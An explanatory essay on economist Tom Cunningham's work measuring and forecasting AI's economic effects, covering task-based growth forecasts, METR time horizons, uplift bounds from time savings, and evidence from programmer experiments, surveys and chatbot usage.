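# Tom Cunningham on measuring and forecasting the economic effects of AI

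## Cunningham's essays and the quantities they estimate

Tom Cunningham is an economist who measures and forecasts the economic effects of artificial intelligence. He worked on OpenAI's economic research team and co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), which studied a large sample of messages and found that most had nothing to do with work. *Wired* reported that when he left the company in 2025, he told colleagues of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. That autumn he joined METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

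His essays mostly concern a problem of conversion. Evidence that AI speeds up some particular piece of work is easy to come by. Getting from there to how much more a person produces, and from that to the output, wages and growth of a country, takes several further steps, and each one needs assumptions. The main texts are these:

- *Economics and Transformative AI* (autumn 2025), a post on his own site. What would economists have to agree on before they could predict the effects of very capable AI?
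- *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (6 November 2025), a draft. What have economists predicted so far, and from what assumptions? It consists of a table of fourteen forecasts, with quotations and a list of assumptions for most of them.
- A draft on time savings and demand theory, the branch of economics that deals with how people change what they buy when prices change. What is an hour saved by AI worth, once people have rearranged their work around it?
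- Three METR posts from the summer of 2026. With Parker Whitfill, Cunningham asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could produce self-sustaining acceleration (22 July). Writing alone, he surveyed ways of measuring what AI agents can do (24 July). With Nate Rush, he looked for a speed-up in the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms (14 August).
- *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), a draft. What would happen to growth and wages if AI could do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot?

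Much of this work is unfinished. Cunningham labels some of the essays as drafts, and the three METR posts appear on METR's *Notes* page, which is reserved for "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation."

### Productivity, GDP and welfare

Four quantities recur in these texts, and they can move in different directions. For example, a tax preparer might do ten returns a week, in 40 hours, and charge $200 for each. If an AI system lets her do twelve in the same time, her labor productivity (output per hour) rises by 20%. If she sells the two extra returns at the old price, she adds $400 a week to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a period. If she instead keeps doing ten returns and works fewer hours, her productivity still rises by 20%, but GDP doesn't change.

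Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Suppose the preparer also bought equipment that raised her capital stock by 25%, and that capital makes up 40% of her costs. The equipment then accounts for about 10 points of the 20% rise (40% of 25%), and the remaining 10 points are a gain in TFP.

Welfare means how well off people are, including benefits they do not pay for. If one of the preparer's clients uses a free chatbot to help him do his own return in an evening and stops paying her, GDP falls by $200 unless she finds another client. But the return still gets done, he prefers the new arrangement, and she has a few hours back.

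Economists who forecast the effects of AI have concentrated on output and productivity. Cunningham's table of fourteen forecasts has a column for consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. This is the usual measure of benefits like those from chatbots, but the entry is "not discussed" for thirteen of the fourteen forecasts.

The growth column also mixes different quantities. Some entries refer to TFP, others to labor productivity or GDP. A gain in TFP makes investment more attractive, which raises capital per worker, so labor productivity rises by more than TFP. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply the TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the gain in labor productivity.

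### From tasks to the whole economy

Most of the cautious forecasts rest on a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks and adds up AI's savings on each. The adding up relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small changes, the gain in total output is the improved task's share times its productivity gain:

gain in TFP ≈ (task 1's share × gain on task 1) + (task 2's share × gain on task 2) + …

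The intuition is about freed resources. If an economy spends 5% of its costs on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, then 0.5% of the economy's resources are available for something else. People will also rearrange what they do, perhaps by ordering more bookkeeping, but when the change is small the extra benefit from rearranging is smaller still and the theorem ignores it. (Whether AI's effect on a task is small enough for this is another matter.)

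Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He began with an estimate that 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or substantially help with them. He assumed that automation would be profitable within ten years for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving in labor costs on those tasks at 27%, and concluded that AI would add at most 0.71% to TFP over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

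Cunningham's summary leaves out labor's share of costs, so multiplying its figures of 4.6% and 27% gives 1.24% rather than 0.71%. Saving 27% of the wages that go into a task saves a smaller share of its total cost, which also includes equipment, buildings and software. With labor at about 57% of costs, the total saving is 27% × 0.57, or 15.4%, and 4.6% of 15.4% is 0.71%. Acemoglu argued that even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on a lot of context, brought the figure below 0.53%.

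The 23% is more doubtful than the other inputs because it comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and computer vision is not what most people now mean by AI at work. But even if automating every exposed task were profitable, the same arithmetic would give only about 3.1% over ten years, or 0.3 points a year. A much larger forecast requires assuming that AI will affect far more than a fifth of tasks, save far more than a quarter of the labor on them, or raise the growth rate in a way this framework leaves out, such as by speeding up research.

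The calculation includes no number for how capable AI is. Acemoglu's inputs reflect judgments and experiments from the early years of chatbots, and when a better model comes out, someone has to decide again how it changes the 20%, the 23% and the 27%.

### No agreed definition, no agreed model

In *Economics and Transformative AI*, Cunningham complained that economists have no standard definition of AI capability and no standard model of AI's effects.

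The spread of forecasts is good evidence for the second complaint. In his table, estimates of extra annual growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points to 30. The table also shows a fair amount of borrowing, so I would not read "no standard model" as meaning that everyone starts from scratch. Economists writing for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adopted Acemoglu's framework, and Aghion and Bunel kept his formula but changed the inputs. The main divide is between this group and the economists who model automation as spreading from task to task as computing power grows, until machines can do nearly everything. The two groups disagree about what AI will become, so the second complaint partly stems from the first.

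Cunningham finds most definitions of AI capability either too vague or too narrow. A definition like "AI that matches humans at most cognitive work" is too vague for an economist because it sets a threshold without giving any way to measure how close a system is to it, and people can disagree about whether a system has reached it. A score on a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is precise, but it covers only those questions and has no natural unit. If one model scores 80% and another 40%, the first is better, but the scores don't show whether it can do twice as much work, ten times as much, or only slightly more.

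### The time horizon

Cunningham prefers METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. (METR has since hired him, though his reasons don't depend on that.) The measure is attractive because economists already count and price hours of skilled work, and because the scale still works as models improve, provided someone can supply longer tasks.

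METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, of roughly this form:

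chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

t is the time the task takes a human, b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons were doubling every seven months. The latest values come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published on 20 November. METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that pace horizons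 grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier pace.

The trend in these time horizons looks more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that carried over to the new tasks, a horizon of one working week could be less than half a week or more than two weeks. Human completion times are also less certain for the new tasks than for the old ones because, as Faisal notes, most of the new times are estimates.

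The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. I therefore wouldn't treat each doubling as an equal step, and I would be even more wary of assuming that each one adds the same amount to the economy.

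The most serious limitation for Cunningham's purposes is the choice of tasks. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knows the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. Ordinary jobs look harder for AI. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam, who calculated horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Even if Naam's estimates are far off, using METR's figure directly in a model of the labor market would give a badly inflated answer.

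Cunningham's July 2026 survey, *Metrics of Agent Ability*, addresses cost, which the time horizon also leaves out. It compares ways of measuring an agent's ability as its performance changes with spending, and relative to human performance. Two agents that each complete an eight-hour task half the time have the same time horizon, even if one uses $10 of computing per attempt and the other $2,000. If failures are easy to spot, the first agent costs $20 per success and the second $4,000, so only the first is cheaper than an engineer who would charge $800 for the job.

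This bears on Acemoglu's 23%, the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating, which depends on cost as much as ability. It also suggests that a single number is the wrong kind of answer, since an agent that does worse than a person on a budget of $100 may do better on a budget of $10,000, or the reverse. METR's *Expenditure Horizon*, published three days before the survey, tries to include spending in the measure for optimization problems, where the aim is to keep improving a result and the task has no set end point. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

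## Turning time saved on tasks into a productivity estimate

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, an unfinished draft dated 18 January, Cunningham (2026) asks how much more you produce in the same hours if AI makes a share s of your work β times faster. The answer depends on how people rearrange their day once part of it goes faster. For a fivefold speedup on a tenth of the working day, the natural first estimate, s × (β − 1), gives a 40% rise in output. That can be right, but the gain could also be under 9% or, in principle, as high as 400%.

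### Elasticity of substitution

Suppose the tax preparer spends 10% of her time writing cover letters to clients. Each return takes her four hours, including 24 minutes for the letter, and AI cuts the letter to about five minutes. If every return needs exactly one letter, the time per return falls from 240 minutes to about 221, and she can prepare 8.7% more returns. Economists call tasks like these perfect complements. The time she spends on the other 90% of the work limits how many returns she can prepare, however quickly she writes the letters.

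If letters and her other work were perfect substitutes, each extra letter would be worth the same to her business however many she had already written. She would then give up everything else, write letters all day and produce five times as much as before, a gain of 400%. No real job is like this, but the figure gives an upper limit on the gain.

The cases in between are described by the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily people shift from one task to another when the relative time they take changes. If letters become 1% quicker to write, she writes about ε% more of them relative to her other work. If ε is 1, a fivefold speedup leads her to write five times as many letters relative to her other work, so they still take up the same share of her day. That share rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

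Cunningham's formula for the gain is:

output after ÷ output before = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1)]^(1 / (ε − 1))

In the formula, s is the share of time spent on the affected tasks before AI. The formula assumes that people divide their time to produce as much as possible, and that ε stays the same however much the time a task takes changes. At ε = 2 the example gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, or 40% more output. At ε = 1 the last exponent would require dividing by zero, but as ε approaches 1 the formula approaches β^s, which in the example is 5^0.1 ≈ 1.175, or 17.5% more output.

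The elasticity matters much less for small speedups. Someone who works 1.1 times as fast on half their tasks gains 4.8% if the tasks are perfect complements and 5.0% if ε = 2. This is why Hulten's theorem can ignore shifts between tasks when speedups are small, but a fivefold speedup is too large for that approximation.

### Time shares before and after AI

Chat logs and surveys of AI users mostly show how people spend their time now, when AI has already changed what they choose to do. The formula needs the share from before. Cunningham works out how much the difference matters for the same fivefold speedup:

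| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the task took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | 400% | impossible |

If the preparer's letters take 10% of her time after AI and every return still needs one, they must have taken about 36% before, so AI has saved her a lot of time. At ε = 2, they took only about 2% before, so AI had little existing work to speed up. Their share grew because letters became quicker to write and she wrote many more of them. The last entry is impossible because with perfect substitutes she would spend all her time on letters, not 10%.

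Cunningham explains the discrepancy by imagining a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so weighting the price cut by their current spending makes the benefit look negligible. Suppose they then start spending 1% of their income on things made of gold. At the old price that gold would have cost a hundred times as much, or their whole income, so they seem to have become twice as rich. But at the old price they would have used steel or bronze instead, which do most of the same jobs.

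The example is also a reason not to assume a constant elasticity. A 10% fall in the price of gold would not lead anyone to make saucepans from it. People would switch only once gold was nearly as cheap as steel, and an elasticity estimated at today's price would not capture that switch. For large changes, Cunningham therefore recommends tracing the whole demand curve, which here means finding how much of a task people choose to do depending on how long it takes.

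The draft also contains a rule of thumb that needs correcting, because Cunningham's own table contradicts it. According to the rule, the simple estimate s × (β − 1) with pre-AI time shares understates the gain when tasks are substitutes and overstates it when they are complements, while post-AI shares do the opposite. But at ε = 2, where tasks are substitutes, the estimate with pre-AI shares is 40%, which is exactly right. At ε = 1.5 the true gain is about 26%, so the same estimate is too high. Pre-AI shares understate the gain only when the elasticity exceeds 2, and post-AI shares never understate it.

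The rule does hold for the elasticity-1 estimate, β^s. With pre-AI shares, 17.5% is too low if the true elasticity is 2 and too high if it is 0.5, and with post-AI shares the errors reverse.

Someone who knows the task's share of time both before and after AI can work out the elasticity and make a better estimate. If a task became five times faster and its share of time rose from 10% to 20%, the elasticity is about 1.5 and output rose by about 26%. This calculation still depends on the elasticity being constant, and few studies record how people spent their time before AI.

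### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026 Cunningham and Parker Whitfill published a METR post that avoids choosing an elasticity. It distinguishes three kinds of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. Old tasks are the mix of work a person would choose without AI, and new tasks are the mix they choose once AI is available. Uplift on old tasks is the time the old mix took without AI divided by the time it would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new mix. Uplift in value is the gain in the worth of what the person produces, after they have rearranged their time. Under some simplifying assumptions:

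uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The main example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day. She produces four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI she could do her old work in six hours, four for the documents and two for the pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%. In a full eight-hour day she could do a third more of everything, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much to her, and the value of her work must have risen by at least 33%.

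The same argument in reverse gives the upper bound. Without AI, her new work would take 12 hours instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%. In the old eight-hour day she could have done two-thirds of that work, but she preferred four of each. Her old output was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as her new output, so the value of her output can have risen by at most 50%.

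The increase in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well one kind of work substitutes for the other. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, an increase of about 41%.

The bounds are much further apart when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one. With the same formula for value, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Measuring only the time saved on current work would overstate the gain in value by more than half, even with perfect timing data.

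Both bounds assume that the engineer's choices reveal what her work is worth. If she thinks AI speeds up pull requests more than it does, she may choose four documents and eight pull requests when 5⅓ of each would have been better, and the argument for the lower bound fails. Developers in METR's early experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is good reason to worry about this mistake. People may also use AI to learn how it works, even if this reduces their output today. METR acknowledges both problems and notes that they could reverse the order of the three measures.

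The bounds also depend on the assumption that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. According to *Brief #11* of Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticized the METR economists' assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that assign a value to each mix of work. The economists acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

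The assumption does matter for some uses of the result, such as estimating how much AI has added to a company's revenue, where it could lead to a large overestimate. Suppose the engineer's work has diminishing returns, so that doubling everything she does raises its value by only 41%. In the first example, the value of her work then rises by 19%, below the supposed minimum of 33%.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical note that accompanies the post, gets around this by measuring value as the time the engineer would have needed before AI to do as well as she does now. That time is about 11.3 hours, or 41% more than eight. It is the same with or without those diminishing returns, because they do not change which mixes of work she prefers.

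If her preferred mix changes as she produces more, there are two such measures. One is how much less time she needs to match her old results, and the other is how much more time she would once have needed to match her new ones. The lower bound still applies to the first and the upper bound to the second, but they no longer bound a single number. The note also has a version in hours saved, for someone who values free time at a constant rate, which does not need the assumption about doing a third more of everything. So the authors' reply is a sound defense of the general ordering, but not of every percentage someone might read from it.

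### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate economy-wide productivity gains from chat logs. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. They matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a database of what workers in each US occupation do, and weighted each task by the time it takes and the wages of those who do it. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if the US took ten years to adopt these models universally and the models never improved.

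METR restates the calculation in two numbers. Claude helps with about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and makes it five times faster. At an elasticity of 1 the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, which METR gives as about 17%. (Without the approximation it is about 19%, which is also roughly what 1.8% a year compounds to over a decade.)

Cunningham had read the inputs differently in his January draft, where he multiplied a 25% share of tasks by the 80% time saving to get a total time saving of about 20%. He described this as assuming an elasticity of 1, but with those inputs an elasticity of 1 would imply about 50% more output. His multiplication gives the time saved on an unchanged list of tasks, which is the perfect-complements case and implies 25% more output. The May figures fit Anthropic's published result much better.

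Two biases affect the 17% estimate in opposite directions. Its O*NET weights describe old tasks, so it leaves out part of the benefit of moving toward work that AI speeds up. METR says one might therefore expect 17% to be a lower bound, but strictly that is true only if the elasticity of substitution between O*NET tasks is at least 1. Uplift on old tasks, which is just under 10% for these inputs, is a lower bound at any elasticity.

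The upward bias comes from applying the fivefold speedup to all the work in each O*NET task. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week preparing documents: nine on reports that AI cannot help with, and one on short memos that AI lets her write five times faster. Her chat logs contain only memos. Applying the 80% time saving on memos to all ten hours suggests that AI saves her eight hours a week on the mix of documents she wrote before using it, when it saves 48 minutes. If she then writes far more memos and fewer reports, preparing documents can still take ten hours a week, in which case data on time shares would not show the change.

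METR thinks this second bias is larger and that 17% is probably an overestimate. The Windfall Trust is not convinced. METR's examples are translating a paragraph into French and writing a memo from source material, but the Trust argues in its newsletter that chatbots can do such jobs from start to finish. It also considers O*NET tasks already fine-grained and sees little reason to divide them further.

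The objection has some force for translation but much less for memos. The O*NET task that METR has in mind covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements, and there is no reason to expect the same speedup on all of them. Tamkin and McCrory point out that Anthropic's existing index could not distinguish a five-minute report from a five-day one. They also acknowledge that people probably bring Claude the work where they expect it to help most. But METR has not measured how much people shift their work within an O*NET task, so the size of the bias is a guess. There is also no natural place to stop dividing tasks into narrower ones. Cunningham's draft has a section headed "Tasks are fake," but it contains only an ellipsis.

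The 80% figure is also questionable, partly because Claude cannot see the time people spend checking and fixing its work after a conversation ends. When Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, the rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That result is respectable, but it mainly shows that Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones. The controlled experiments they cite found time savings of at most 56%, and one found a loss. If the true average saving on the same 11% of work were 40%, the productivity gain at an elasticity of 1 would be about 6%.

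### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham's draft ends with working notes about a puzzle. AI seems to make people much faster at tasks that fill a large part of their day, yet they do not seem to get correspondingly more done. He suggests that AI mostly makes new tasks worth doing, much as a Cadillac becomes worth buying if its price falls to that of a Toyota. A Toyota buyer who switches is better off, but by less than the old price difference, because they never valued the Cadillac that much more than the Toyota.

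METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham's example is spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours without it. He now does 16 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, so uplift on new tasks is about twofold. But if he would never have given up more than half an hour of other work for those reviews, they are worth at most half an hour to him. Subtracting the five minutes he spends leaves a gain of at most 25 minutes, or about 5% of the day.

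Cunningham and Whitfill describe a similar case. One of them started building personal apps with the coding agent Claude Code once the model behind it could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the work involved, but not enough for him to bother. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. They show that for such tasks, the time saved can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

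This could help explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows modestly. It also fits a survey by METR (2026), in which technical workers reported a median speedup of 3× but only a 1.4 to 2× increase in the value of their work. The Windfall Trust thinks Cadillac tasks may be a more convincing explanation for the gap than measurement error or slow adoption. That seems premature, because nobody has measured how much AI use consists of such tasks, and all three explanations could be true at once.

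The draft suggests two ways to find out. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or they could make AI slightly more annoying to use, for instance by requiring a few minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles before each task. People would then abandon the tasks worth little more than the time they now take. Repeating the experiment with longer delays would trace out the demand curve.

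### Working back from output

A productivity estimate can also start from an increase in output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a formula like Cunningham's to estimate the overall uplift per researcher from this figure. Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI does not speed up the other half. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8×.

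The result hardly changes with the elasticity. At 0.5, researchers must have cut coding to 17% of their time and written code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, which gives an uplift of 2.75×. At 2, coding takes 83% of their time, the speedup is only 4.8×, and the uplift is 2.91×. If Kwa had known only that coding was eight times faster, the same elasticities would have given anything from 2.2× to 4.5×. The increase in output is more informative than the speedup because it already reflects how people rearranged their time. The two uplifts are this close partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

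More code need not mean more useful code, which is the Cadillac problem again. Kwa says METR staff now generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate, from METR's early experiment, is 1.83 times as many. Correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers the uplift to between 1.84× and 2.08×. Researchers may also write code because writing it with AI is fun.

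Kwa still puts the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5×, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would help narrow the range for the elasticity. If coding still takes about half their day, the elasticity is close to 1.

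## Checking estimates against experiments, usage and output

Every uplift formula needs a measured speedup, and the most direct way to get one is an experiment that randomly assigns who may use AI. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind on programmers in early 2025 and tried to repeat it later that year. By then, many programmers found AI so useful that they would not take part.

### METR's experiments with programmers

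Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

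The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, and they knew their projects so well that they could learn little from AI. A secondary finding is still relevant: when AI was allowed, programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. Since the work also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked, so counting lines would have shown a productivity gain.

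METR began its second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in a METR (2026) report that Cunningham co-wrote:

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, later experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, later experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

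Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

The main problem is that more programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and they were probably the ones who expected to gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

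Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a programmer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, AI cuts the total time by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. But an experiment that includes only the nine short tasks would find a saving of 5%.

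A complete list of tasks would not resolve the question, because some tasks, like the 20-hour one, could be Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that the tasks in its experiments fall between old tasks and new tasks, so the results do not isolate either kind of uplift.

Recording time had also become harder. A programmer who starts an AI agent, works on something else for two hours and then spends ten minutes checking the result could report ten minutes or more than two hours. Some programmers failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

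An outside reanalysis supports the worry about missing tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a substantial benefit. If programmers could tell in advance where AI would help, the tasks they withheld were probably among those where it would have helped most.

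METR has considered several new designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop people from withholding any, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on it. Shorter experiments with higher pay look more promising, though they would show little about how people reorganize their work over months.

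### Self-reports

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, avoids the problem of asking anyone to give up AI. Respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2× in value and 3× in speed. The value figure is a range because METR asked about value in three differently worded questions. It meant two of them to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably.

The respondents estimated that their gain in value had been 1.3× a year earlier, in March 2025. At about that time, METR's first experiment measured a slowdown. These were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the programmers in the experiment misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

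METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

For programmers in early 2026, the experiment probably understates the gain and the survey probably overstates it, so the actual gain could be anywhere from a few percent to a doubling.

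### What people use chatbots for

Chat logs cover far more people than experiments do, but they don't show how long tasks would have taken without AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative sample of conversations, classified by an automated system. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Work messages more than tripled in a year, but non-work messages grew eightfold, and the non-work share rose from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while computer programming made up only about 4%.

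David Deming, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that this was "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains." That inference is weaker than it sounds because the study covers only ChatGPT's consumer product, which leaves out the specialized tools that many programmers use. The number of work messages can also grow rapidly while their share falls, and the study counts a request to fix a company's contract the same as a request for a recipe.

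The finding that personal use dominates seems to hold more widely. A later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), put coursework in its own category and still classified 55% to 64% of conversations as personal.

In Cunningham's simple model, chatbots share knowledge that some people already have with people who lack it. An electrician has no reason to ask a chatbot how to wire a socket, but may well ask about a tax form. If the model is right, people should mostly ask about things outside their own expertise, beginners should gain more than experts, and people should start doing some of the jobs they used to pay experts to do.

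The evidence on beginners is mostly favorable. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review the economist Alex Imas updates as studies appear, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, they resolved 14–15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, and the most skilled gained very little. In an experiment in Argentina, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. Most of the gap returned when participants worked without AI, as one would expect if the less educated ones had relied on the AI's knowledge without learning it.

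But some results point the other way. When small-business owners in Kenya got an AI adviser, those already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker businesses did 8–10% worse, apparently because their owners couldn't tell which advice to follow.

The model also leaves out speed. Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, and many writing requests are for editing or translating text that the user supplies. Someone who could have done the editing themselves uses ChatGPT to save time rather than to get knowledge they lack.

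A larger gap is that AI now discovers things nobody knew. Cunningham and Nate Rush address this in their August 2026 note for METR by distinguishing AI that shares knowledge from AI that creates it. They suggest the change may come from training models on real-world feedback, such as whether an answer works, and not only on what people have written.

### AI's contribution to output in 2024

Cunningham roughly estimates that AI contributed 0.5% of output in 2024, which would be about $145 billion for the United States. He draws on four kinds of evidence: AI companies' revenue, the hours workers say they save, how much users would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and self-reports from Denmark.

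Revenue gives a lower bound on AI's value to its users, since customers who pay for it presumably value it at no less than the price. But in 2024 they paid far less than $145 billion, and most chatbot users paid nothing.

An estimate based on hours saved is higher. In a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that Imas summarizes, US workers reported time savings of about 1.4% of all working hours. If labor accounts for about 57% of costs, as in Acemoglu's calculation, 1.4% more labor would produce about 0.8% more output. The gain would be 0.5% only if workers put a little under two-thirds of the saved time into work of ordinary value and took the rest as leisure or spent it on things that mattered less.

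The amount people would accept to give up chatbots is a different measure because it includes personal use. If 80 million Americans would each need $100 a month, the total would be $96 billion a year, or about a third of a percent of GDP. Most of that benefit isn't counted in GDP. Some of it may be the value users place on the same saved hours, so adding this estimate to one based on time savings could count those hours twice.

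Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys to official records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI affects. In firms that provided both chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But in the records they found no effect on earnings, hours or wages, and they ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. These results are consistent with a contribution of 0.5%, but the contribution could also be much smaller, since workers can save time without producing more.

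The figure of 0.5% is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for AI's benefits in 2024. But the four sources do not all measure output, so an estimate of the effect on GDP alone should probably be lower.

### What GDP leaves out

Cunningham expects GDP to miss much of the benefit from chatbots. His example is a homeowner who fixes her garage door with a chatbot's advice instead of paying a repairer. She is better off, but GDP falls by the fee she would have paid.

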